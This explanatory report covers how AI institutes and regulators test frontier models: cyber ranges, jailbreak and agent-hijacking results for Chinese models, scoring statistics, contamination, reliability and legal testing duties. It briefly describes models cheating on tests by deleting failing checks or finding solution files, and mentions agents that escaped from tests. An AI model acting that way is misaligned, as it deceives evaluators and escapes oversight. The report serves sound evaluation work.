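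AISI wrote that Mythos Preview could both discover and exploit weaknesses on its own. Epoch AI does not dispute this, but it doubts that the model's big improvement was in discovery. AISI's ranges can't settle the question, because their designers built a route for the attacker into each network. Testing discovery properly would mean giving old and new models the same budget to search real software, and Epoch AI found no public benchmark of that kind that was still hard enough for the best models.

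### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's longest public record concerns Chinese models, which the AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate. In September 2025 CAISI published its first evaluation, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In software engineering and cybersecurity, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. CAISI also tested how often the models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives and compared the models' costs and downloads.

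The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the findings as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". A tester with a political mandate to compare American and "adversary" AI has a reason to favour the American side, so its methods deserve close scrutiny.

CAISI reduces each model's results to a single ability score with a method from educational testing called item response theory. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model completes the task is

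p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a one-half probability of completing the task. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the table of results, then rescales the abilities so that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of completing any given task. In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI scored that model at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. A lead of 460 points means about 14 times the odds, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro completes half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

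CAISI then compares the score with those of earlier American models to express the gap in months. By this measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, released roughly eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only about two months. Both sets of results could be accurate, because CAISI and DeepSeek mostly used different benchmarks, and CAISI got the same score as DeepSeek when it repeated one of the company's tests. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results and included two that developers could not easily have trained on, because the questions are not public. On one of these, a set of abstract puzzles, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46%, Claude Opus 4.6 63% and GPT-5.5 79%.

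This is a strong reason to trust CAISI's estimate over DeepSeek's, but the single number still leaves out a lot. The method assumes that all the tasks measure one general ability, yet DeepSeek V4 Pro was almost level with GPT-5.5 in mathematics and far behind in cybersecurity. CAISI weights five fields equally, and a different weighting would give a different lag. It also ran only some of the capture-the-flag challenges on DeepSeek V4 Pro and used the statistical model to estimate the full score of 32%.

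The GLM-5.2 assessment has similar contrasts, shown here in percentages:

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build attacks on known browser flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult capture-the-flag challenges | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewrite programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
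| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

The models score almost the same on the science questions, but on ExploitBench the best model scores more than twice as high as GLM-5.2. CAISI placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall and with Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cybersecurity.

AISI's separate tests largely agree with CAISI's. On AISI's short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 also matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the cyber range "The Last Ones", it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, AISI found a gap of five months on the short tasks and a larger one on the range. CAISI's estimate of eight months is at the long end, but it covers four other fields besides cybersecurity. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September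 2025, so the gap seems to have shrunk. AISI values this measurement because the gap is roughly how long defenders have before anyone can download a model with abilities like those of today's best closed models.

The joint test of Kimi K3 also showed a gap. On ExploitBench the model scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%. It did not gain the ability to run arbitrary code on the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 tasks on average. CAISI alone had given GLM-5.2 21.4% on the same benchmark two weeks earlier. That difference is larger than the stated error of 0.9 points, so small gaps between reports deserve caution. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. That one success may matter more to a defender than the average, because Moonshot planned to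 publish the weights within days and an attacker can keep trying.

Some of CAISI's later findings were less favourable to American models, which makes its evaluations more credible. In 2025 it reported that an American model did the same work as DeepSeek's best model for 35% less, but in May 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. In its 2025 hijacking tests, DeepSeek agents followed an attacker's instructions 12 times as often as American agents. GLM-5.2 later resisted every publicly known hijacking attack that CAISI tried, though tailored attacks succeeded sooner against it than against the American models.

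Political content remained part of the tests. When CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model's answers matched about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. In its published work on models and politics, AISI has instead studied how far any model can change people's views. It found that larger models were more persuasive, and that the methods that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate.

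### What the developer and the public learn

Developers get the results first. AISI passes its findings to the developer, which can use them to strengthen safeguards and decide how to release the model, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre and the government's defence scientists. CAISI's agreements similarly provide for information sharing and "voluntary product improvements".

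AISI publishes cyber results for named American models, including the number of attempts, the token budget and the limits of the test. It publishes much less about biology and chemistry. Its trends report names no models or companies, and AISI withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't repeat many of its tests. Its cyber results can also be hard to reuse. Epoch AI had to read many of the scores off AISI's charts, and it left the "Cooling Tower" result out of its index because AISI had not published the average number of steps.

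CAISI's reports are easier to check. The one on GLM-5.2 describes the servers, budgets, safeguards and statistical method, and many of the benchmarks are public. But the full reports that CAISI has published since 2025 cover Chinese models, and American models appear in them only for comparison. CAISI published its scores for Mythos Preview, for example, in a table in the GLM-5.2 report. There is no detailed public record of most of the 40 or more evaluations it ran up to May 2026. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

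## What makes a test result trustworthy?

In two reports from July 2026, GLM-5.2 got different scores on the same benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks called ExploitBench. To use such scores, readers need to know how much of a score comes from the model and how much from luck or the testers' choices.

Two documents from 2026 advise testers on this. CAISI released a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2) on 30 January. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which builds on that draft. Both are voluntary and cover tests that a program can mark. NIST took comments on 800-2 until 31 March and does not appear to have issued a final version. The Network was still referring readers to the draft in July.

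### From the purpose to the report

NIST's draft contains nine practices for technical staff at organisations that build, use or test AI systems. Two cover the purpose of the test and the choice of benchmark, four cover designing and running the test, and three cover analysing and reporting the results.

Testers should first write down which ability they want to measure and how someone will use the result, as Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI*. "Can this model hack?" is too vague. A usable purpose is to find out whether a model can exploit known browser flaws without human help, so that a company can decide who gets access. The use also affects what to measure. A business choosing a model for customer service cares about typical performance. For high-stakes risks, the best or worst that a model can do may matter more. Princeton University's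 *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the NIST draft allows for this.

The Network adds that testers should state what they are leaving out and measure each skill separately. If a chemistry test is full of complicated diagrams, a low score could mean that the model is weak at chemistry or that it has trouble reading the diagrams. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's institute advises testers with few resources to start by asking which results would change the next decision.

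According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, network members have not settled whether a test should always start from a risk model, because many tests don't try to measure risk. For tests of dangerous capabilities, though, the biology trials strongly suggest that testers need one.

When choosing a benchmark, testers should record whether it measures the ability being tested or only something related to it. The Network recommends reading some of the questions by hand and checking that they are neither too easy nor too hard. GLM-5.2 and its American rivals scored almost the same on the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, which has become too easy to distinguish between them well.

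Automated benchmarks work best when the tasks are structured, the answers are easy to verify and neither changes much over time. This biases what gets tested, because testers who want automatic marking will tend to pick abilities that a program can mark. A program can easily mark a multiple-choice question about a virus, but not a novice's attempt to grow one. The Network therefore wants testers to justify choosing automatic marking.

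Testing models fairly can mean giving them all the same prompt or giving each one a prompt that shows what it can do. The choice depends on the purpose of the test. A single prompt suits a comparison of how models respond to that prompt, but it can understate what one of them is able to do. For that reason, CAISI used Z.ai's own prompt to test GLM-5.2 in mathematics. Whichever prompts testers use, the Network says they should always mark every model's answers in the same way.

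The service that runs a model can also affect its results. Some services store a model's weights at lower precision to save money, or limit how much text the model can take in, which may make it do worse. The Network's remedy is to try a few questions first and compare the results with published scores. CAISI did much the same when it repeated two of Z.ai's tests.

Deciding whether to give the model internet access is especially important because the model may look up the answers. Models can also score well without solving the task in other ways, such as deleting a check that their code fails or finding a solution file left in the test environment. The Network recommends switching off the internet unless the task needs it and having a second model search the transcripts for cheating. It also recommends checking the second model against human judgement on a sample, as testers should do with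 any model that marks answers.

People still need to read some of the raw output. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), an American civil rights group, followed NIST's draft guidance when it tested whether language models steer homebuyers to different areas by race. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) reports that manual checks found invented information and faulty prompt templates that the automatic scoring had missed. NFHA also warned that the company behind the model that scores the answers may withdraw it, which would make it impossible to repeat the same test.

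The way a tester combines repeated attempts can greatly change a score. If a model solves a task on 30% of attempts, its average score is 30%. Its chance of passing is 97% if one success in ten attempts is enough, a measure called pass@10, but 16% if it must succeed on at least three of five attempts. All three figures are correct, but only pass@10 describes an attacker who can keep trying, so a score is of little use unless the tester explains how attempts were combined.

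Testers should also keep full records, including the model version, the settings, every answer and the reasons for every mark. Some institutes go further and preregister a test, agreeing on the experiments and drafting the report before they start work with the model. The Network calls this best practice. Preregistration makes it harder to drop a benchmark because the result was unwelcome. CAISI took part of this precaution with DeepSeek V4 Pro by choosing its benchmarks before seeing the results.

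NIST recommends that the final report include a margin of error and results for individual questions as well as the average, and that its claims go no further than the test supports. It describes publishing full transcripts as an emerging practice. In February the Network's members agreed that a report should describe each test separately and explain its main findings in terms a non-specialist can follow.

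### What the two documents leave out

The Network's document does not cover how to interpret results, so a tester who follows it gets a score and a margin of error but no guidance on what they mean. It also leaves out agent tasks, which have produced the most alarming results in cybersecurity. NIST's draft does cover agents. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), from a small advocacy group called The Box Commons, praises the draft's advice on scaffolds, limits on tokens, time and cost, and when to stop an open-ended task. AISI expects the Network's next round of guidance to focus on agents.

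The same comment criticises the draft for treating a test as a single event. The draft gives no advice on how often to repeat a test or which changes to a model should prompt a new one. This gap is serious. In AISI's tests of Mythos Preview, a newer checkpoint completed a cyber range that the earlier one had failed. The Box Commons also points out that the draft doesn't discuss certification, which would need fixed pass marks.

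The Network assumes that testers will use existing benchmarks, and gives no advice on building new ones. A separate NIST draft proposes a four-stage method for organisations that want to design their own tests, according to the American National Standards Institute's notice *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). NIST also has a draft on human uplift studies, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

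### How far does a score generalise?

A score of 50% on 100 questions can support the claim that the model gets about half of those questions right, or the broader claim that it would get about half of all similar questions right. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, published by NIST as AI 800-3) calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy". The two often have nearly the same value but very different margins of error.

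Suppose a tester puts 100 questions to a model ten times each. The model gets 50 of them right every time and the other 50 wrong every time, so it scores 50%. A careless tester might treat the 1,000 answers as 1,000 independent coin tosses. The standard error, a measure of how much a score would typically vary by chance, would then be

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, so the tester would report 50% plus or minus 3 points.

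Suppose a model answers 100 questions ten times each and scores 50%, and its first answer to a question is enough to predict the other nine. The 1,000 answers are not independent, so the repeats add almost nothing to what the tester knows about how the model would do on other questions. For that purpose the sample size is 100. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, and the result should be reported as 50% plus or minus 10 points, which is two standard errors.

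The careless calculation is also wrong for the narrower claim about these 100 questions. Its margin of plus or minus 3 is too wide, because another run would very probably give 50% again.

With n questions and k runs of each, the square of the standard error for new questions is

B/n + W/(nk).

B is the variance between questions, which is large when the model finds some questions much harder than others. W is the average variance within a question, which is large when the model often answers the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. For a claim about the tested questions alone, only the second term applies. In the example, B is 0.25 and W is zero. Extra runs reduce only the second term, which is already zero, so the tester would need about 1,000 questions to get the margin down to 3 points.

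A second model might have a 50% chance of answering each of the 100 questions correctly on every run. It would also score about 50%, but B would be zero and W would be 0.25. Ten runs of each question would then give as much information as 1,000 independent answers, so a margin of plus or minus 3 percentage points would be right for both claims.

CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, with an error of 0.9 points, which is very small for 41 tasks. That error probably describes how much the score would vary on those same tasks, not how the model would do against other browser flaws. Even on the same benchmark, a later score was 2.6 points higher, at 24%. A different set-up may explain part of the difference, and NIST's draft warns that a statistical analysis may not account for factors such as prompt format.

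### The mixed model

Keller and colleagues propose to estimate generalised accuracy with a generalised linear mixed model, a method that other sciences have long used. In its simplest textbook form for right-or-wrong answers, it starts from the formula that CAISI uses to rank models and adds an assumption about the questions:

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)), where δⱼ ~ N(0, σ²).

As in CAISI's ranking, θᵢ is the ability of model i, δⱼ is the difficulty of question j, and pᵢⱼ is the probability of a correct answer on one run. The new part means the difficulties follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of zero and a variance of σ². A larger σ² means the questions differ more in difficulty. The statistical model is "mixed" because it treats each ability as fixed and the difficulties as random draws from a larger pool of questions.

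Benchmark accuracy is the average of pᵢⱼ over the questions in the test. Generalised accuracy is the average over the whole bell curve, including questions that nobody has written yet. This second average can differ from the model's chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on such a question, but if σ is 3, its average over all questions is only a little above 60%.

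Keller and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on 22 leading models with three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite, which covers several languages. The estimated accuracies were similar across methods, but the margins of error differed. According to NIST's summary of the report, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond but not in generalised accuracy. For those pairs, a tester can say that one model did better on the test, but not that it is better at questions of that kind.

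For generalised accuracy, the mixed model gave the narrowest intervals and a simple average the widest. The mixed model is more precise because it makes extra assumptions. If the questions fall into an easy group and a hard group, for instance, a bell curve may describe them badly, and a narrow interval could give false confidence. Testers can check some of the model's assumptions against the data.

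It also separates variation between questions from variation across repeat runs of the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one made up of word problems about small tables and the other asking whether an argument is logically valid. Compared with the logic task, the models' results on the table task varied less when a question was repeated but more from question to question. A tester who wanted a more precise score would therefore gain relatively more from new questions on the table task and from repeat runs on the logic task.

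The estimated difficulties also showed that chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the models. Surprisingly, the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to these estimates. People and models may find different things difficult, or the labels may be wrong. This is a reason to check the difficulty levels of AISI's cyber tasks against models' results, though evidence from science questions may not apply to hacking.

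Statistical methods cannot fix an unsuitable set of questions. The estimate of how a model would perform on new questions assumes that the old ones are a fair sample of some larger group.

### Questions the model has seen before

A margin of error also doesn't account for contamination, which occurs when a model's training data include a test's questions or answers. The model may then reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out. Suppose 30 of 100 questions have leaked, and a model gets all of those right and half of the other 70. It would score 65% each time it took the test, but only 50% on fresh questions.

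In its draft, NIST tells testers to consider contamination when they choose a benchmark, and the Network recommends keeping the questions, the answers or both private. Even when the questions are private, a model can still improve its score by training on the test's format. The Network doesn't estimate how much contamination usually adds to a score.

Keeping test questions secret stops outsiders from checking them and possibly catching errors in the answer keys, which are common enough to matter. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and methods, but would withhold sensitive material, such as questions on chemical weapons or cyberattacks, to prevent misuse and contamination.

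Another solution is to have a neutral organisation hold the questions and run the tests. NIST is trying this with its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Under the programme's road map (NIST, 2026), an organisation with an unpublished dataset can submit it along with a task, and a developer can submit a model. NIST runs the model on the hidden data and publishes the score with a measure of uncertainty. The owner of the data learns how good models are at its task, and the developer sees how its model compares with rivals on a test that none of them could have trained for. Taking part is voluntary. NIST protects both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that is not secret.

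The programme is still very small. It started in summer 2026 with three tests and results from a single model, and NIST hopes that it will eventually have hundreds. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists the first three:

| Test | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Control of quantum dots, tiny structures that trap single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking of variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
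| Recognition of public safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

None of these concerns a dangerous capability, but testers of dangerous capabilities can adopt AITE's practice of never showing the questions to the people who build a model. This is harder to guarantee when an institute tests a closed model over the developer's connection, because the questions then pass through the developer's computers.

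Keeping test data hidden also doesn't make a result general. With 10,000 independent trials, the margin of error on an error rate is at most about 1 percentage point, but that margin applies only to genome images of that sort. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar results on new data and tasks, and say that some generalisation may become possible once the programme has many more of both.

### What an average hides

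Researchers at Princeton University objected to NIST's draft for a different reason. They argued that even a precise score on clean questions reveals little about how a model will behave, because average accuracy hides unreliability. They had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, measuring twelve aspects of reliability taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

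The Princeton researchers group these aspects under four headings. Consistency is whether an agent does the same thing when it gets the same task again. Robustness is whether it still works when its surroundings change, such as when an instruction is reworded or a connection fails. Predictability is whether it can predict when it is likely to fail. Safety is how much damage its failures do.

The same agent often succeeded on one run and failed on the next under identical conditions. Many agents coped well with technical faults, such as a service that didn't respond, but failed when someone phrased the instruction differently. Most could not tell which tasks they would get right. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy on standard benchmarks rose steadily, but an overall measure of these three kinds of reliability improved only slightly.

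Transcripts revealed problems that final scores did not. On τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, the most common violation across all the models was a wrong charge or refund. An accuracy score counts that as one failure, the same as an answer in the wrong format.

The researchers describe their findings as preliminary and based on a limited set of benchmarks, and the newest models they tested are about a year old. Some of the unreliability they measured came from the tests themselves, because an agent that is rightly confident looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. When they used only τ-bench tasks with verified answers, almost all the agents predicted their own success more accurately.

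The Princeton researchers' dispute with NIST is partly about emphasis. NIST's draft already covers repeated runs, sensitivity to prompts and worst-case behaviour, but it presents the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and used five per task. They also want testers to reword instructions, change data formats, deliberately cause technical faults and ask the agent how confident it is.

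Their argument is strongest for businesses that want an agent to work alone. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough if a person checks its work, but not if nobody does. Unreliability can offer less protection against misuse than it seems to. Of the two imaginary models that scored 50%, one always solves the same 50 of the 100 tasks, so it would still solve only 50 if it had ten attempts at each. The other has an even chance on every attempt, so with ten attempts at each task it would solve almost all 100 at least once. An attacker who can tell when an attack has worked would prefer the second model, while a business might prefer the first because it could learn which jobs not to give it.

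The more steps an attack has, the more a model's unreliability protects the target. If an attack has 32 steps and a single failure ends it, a model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes the attack only 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the attack more than 70% of the time. Real agents can often retry a failed step, so the effect is usually smaller, but a modest gain in reliability could still matter more than a new skill.

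Testers could serve both businesses and security officials by publishing how often a model succeeds at each task, along with its average success rate. AISI already has the data from its repeated attempts. But a list of the dangerous tasks a model can do reliably would also be useful to someone who wants to misuse the model.

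## How do governments and companies write the standards, and which are binding?

The guidance from NIST and the Network is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act legally requires the makers of the most capable models to evaluate them and lets a public authority check the results. California and New York rely mainly on disclosure, so a large developer must publish how it tests its models and then do what it said. The US federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. Companies contributed to most of these texts, and people disagree about whether that makes the standards better informed or just easier to meet.

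### Drafts that anyone can comment on

NIST publishes a draft, takes comments for two or three months, and then revises the text, though it doesn't have to accept any of the comments. Anyone can comment, but the process favours organisations that can spare technical staff to read a long document about statistics and prompts.

NFHA, a civil rights group, and seventeen other organisations, including Common Cause and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, signed a letter on the benchmark draft. They argued that the most important decision is what to measure, which is made before any testing. A team can follow every later practice and still miss racial discrimination if nobody set out to look for it. They also warned that developers tend to optimise their models for whatever an influential framework measures, so problems the framework omits can go unaddressed in the models.

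The groups wanted NIST to require tests for discrimination wherever civil rights law applies, involve lawyers and compliance staff in designing tests, and tell testers what to do when they find harm. NIST can't meet the first request because its guideline is voluntary. The groups have a stronger case on priorities, because CAISI's mandate centres on national security and discrimination is unlikely to get much of its attention unless outsiders press for it.

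### A research agreement: DualChem

A company has a much more direct role when it builds a test with the government. The chemistry benchmark DualChem came out of a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract between a US federal laboratory and an outside partner. Under such a contract, the laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but can't pay the partner.

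Scale AI and CAISI announced their agreement in February 2025, and the benchmark appeared on 28 October 2026. Scale's policy head told FedScoop that the company had experience building evaluations, while the government knew more about the risks and could bring the right people together. Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government picked chemistry. Experts then curated the questions, reviewers with doctorate-level knowledge checked them, and Scale tested about 30 frontier models on them.

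Earlier benchmarks in this area mostly used openly harmful requests. DualChem uses ambiguous questions, where the same procedure could produce a useful material or a dangerous one. The researchers expected models to answer more readily when a question had high benefit and low risk, and to refuse more often when it had low benefit and high risk, but they found no such pattern. The models also rated the seriousness of questions considerably differently from the experts.

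Scale keeps the questions private. It says the government must interpret the results and make the policy decisions. Scale has also offered to build similar tests in any other field the government cares about.

The arrangement creates a potential conflict of interest. Scale sells testing services to private companies as well as public agencies, and Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of it in 2025. The government may use Scale's test on Meta and its rivals. Nothing suggests that Meta's stake affected the questions, and Scale had less room to steer the work because the government chose the subject. But the question set is private, so outsiders have to trust that CAISI reviewed it carefully.

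### Getting the same result twice

Governments also write standards together. The Network's members ran three joint testing exercises between late 2024 and mid-2025. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, on several languages, and on whether it invented facts when answering from a given text. Although the institutes had agreed on the tests, small differences in their methods and in how they hosted the model changed the results.

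The second exercise covered ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu. Translation added another source of disagreement, because a question can become easier or lose its harmful meaning in another language. Grading added one too, because a language model that grades English answers well may grade Telugu answers badly, so people had to check its grades. In the third exercise the institutes tested agents. Some institutes looked for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and others tested hacking ability. Results for agents are even harder to compare, because testers have to agree on the tools, the number of steps, the token budget and what counts as success, and because an early difference between two runs can make everything after it different.

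This experience probably explains why the Network's later guidance covers ordinary matters such as hosting and record-keeping at such length. The problem continues, as the two different ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 show.

Shared software may do more than shared guidance to make testing consistent. Testers who follow the same written advice still make dozens of small choices differently, but most of those differences disappear when they run the same code with the same settings. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted AISI's tools. According to AISI's account, it presented its new Engineering Playbook at the Network's July 2026 meeting in Seoul, which companies and civil society groups also attended. None of this needed a vote to become common practice. The danger is that any mistake in the shared tools will affect everyone who uses them.

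### What companies and AISI write without a mandate

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 as an industry body for safety. Its reports come closest to a common account of how companies test models. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* described the measurement of AI safety as "still relatively immature". A later technical report, *Frontier Capability Assessments*, covers procedures for testing whether a model could raise the risk of weapons development, advanced cyberattacks or some kinds of autonomous behaviour.

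That report describes emerging practice across the field and, by design, omits what any one organisation does. It is therefore much more useful to a new tester learning the vocabulary and methods than to someone checking whether a particular member follows them.

Companies' own safety policies are more specific. At the Seoul summit of May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies on severe risks, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. All the policies in the study's original 2024 version used capability thresholds, but each company had chosen its own. The policies began as voluntary promises, but California has since given them legal force.

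The AI Security Institute (AISI) wants to move the companies' practices closer together. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, sets out the practices and controls AISI considers most urgent. AISI argues that AI progress has outpaced several existing practices, and that risks now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. It plans to work out the details with developers and others, and the results could later contribute to formal technical standards. AISI says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

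There is a reasonable case for voluntary testing, because the methods change every few months and a company may show more to a partner than to a regulator that could use the information against it. AISI has also achieved a good deal through cooperation, including finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. But voluntary testing is least effective with careless or hurried developers, where it would matter most.

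British MPs have reached a similar view. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that incidents are disclosed, or that any action follows when AISI's assessment of a model differs from the company's. The committee proposed a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and powers to restrict or halt a release. A British law would be limited in practice because most of the leading developers are in the United States or China. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham urged nations to rally behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). His call for international agreement does not yet impose a testing requirement.

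### The European Union: a legal duty to test

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model fail or misbehave. The duty applies to any company that puts such a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. "State of the art" is open to interpretation, but the Act lets companies rely on a code of practice to show compliance until there is a formal European standard.

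The code's safety chapter supplies much of the missing detail. A company that signs it must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation of people. It must evaluate the model for these risks, then report the results to the AI Office and explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

The code also requires signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one the company has already shown to be safe, or the company searched early and could not find anyone suitable. The second exception is understandable, since few organisations can do this work, but it means that a shortage of evaluators weakens the rule.

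The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting. About a thousand participants, including developers, academics and civil society groups, commented on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. Developers had their own workshops with the experts because they would have to carry out the measures. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that this gave the companies privileged access while other participants had far fewer chances to be heard.

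Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went well beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act, but it has to show that it complies in some other way and can expect more questions from the AI Office.

The duty to evaluate took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can require access through the developer's API or by deeper technical means, including the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can make the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access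 for an evaluation.

The Commission does not routinely inspect models, though. It may evaluate one when it cannot tell from the documents whether the company complies, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. By then the model may have been in use for months. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had these powers for only four months. It has reportedly questioned developers about agents that escaped from tests, but nobody yet knows how strictly it will judge an evaluation.

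### California and New York: publish a plan and follow it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than a set amount of computation. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which thresholds they use and how they use outside assessors. The law defines a catastrophe, roughly, as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

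The company must then follow its framework. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, including the results and how much outsiders took part. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

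SB 53 does not specify which tests to run or how well a company must run them, and it doesn't require outside assessment. A company that promises to run uplift trials before every major release breaks the law if it skips one, while a company that promises only "appropriate evaluations" can legally skip the trial. Making a more specific promise therefore carries more legal risk. A company may change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

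Disclosure still has some force. Even vague promises are public, so journalists, customers and rival companies can compare them. It is also illegal to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company can't claim to have run a test it didn't run without legal risk.

California is trying to improve the supply of people who can check such claims. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in early September, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. A certificate can help a buyer or a court decide whom to believe, but the state will first have to settle what a competent evaluation looks like. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance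 elsewhere in the country and abroad.

New York's RAISE Act will not take effect until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Large developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature originally passed would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that ban.

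Penalties are much larger in Europe than in the two states. A company with $50 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to $1.5 billion under the AI Act, compared with up to $1 million for a violation in California. Bad publicity probably deters a company of that size more than the Californian fine does.

Congress could also override both state laws. Senators negotiating a federal bill in September 2026 wanted it to override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In exchange, the draft would have imposed a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November election, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

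### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control for companies that train and release frontier models.

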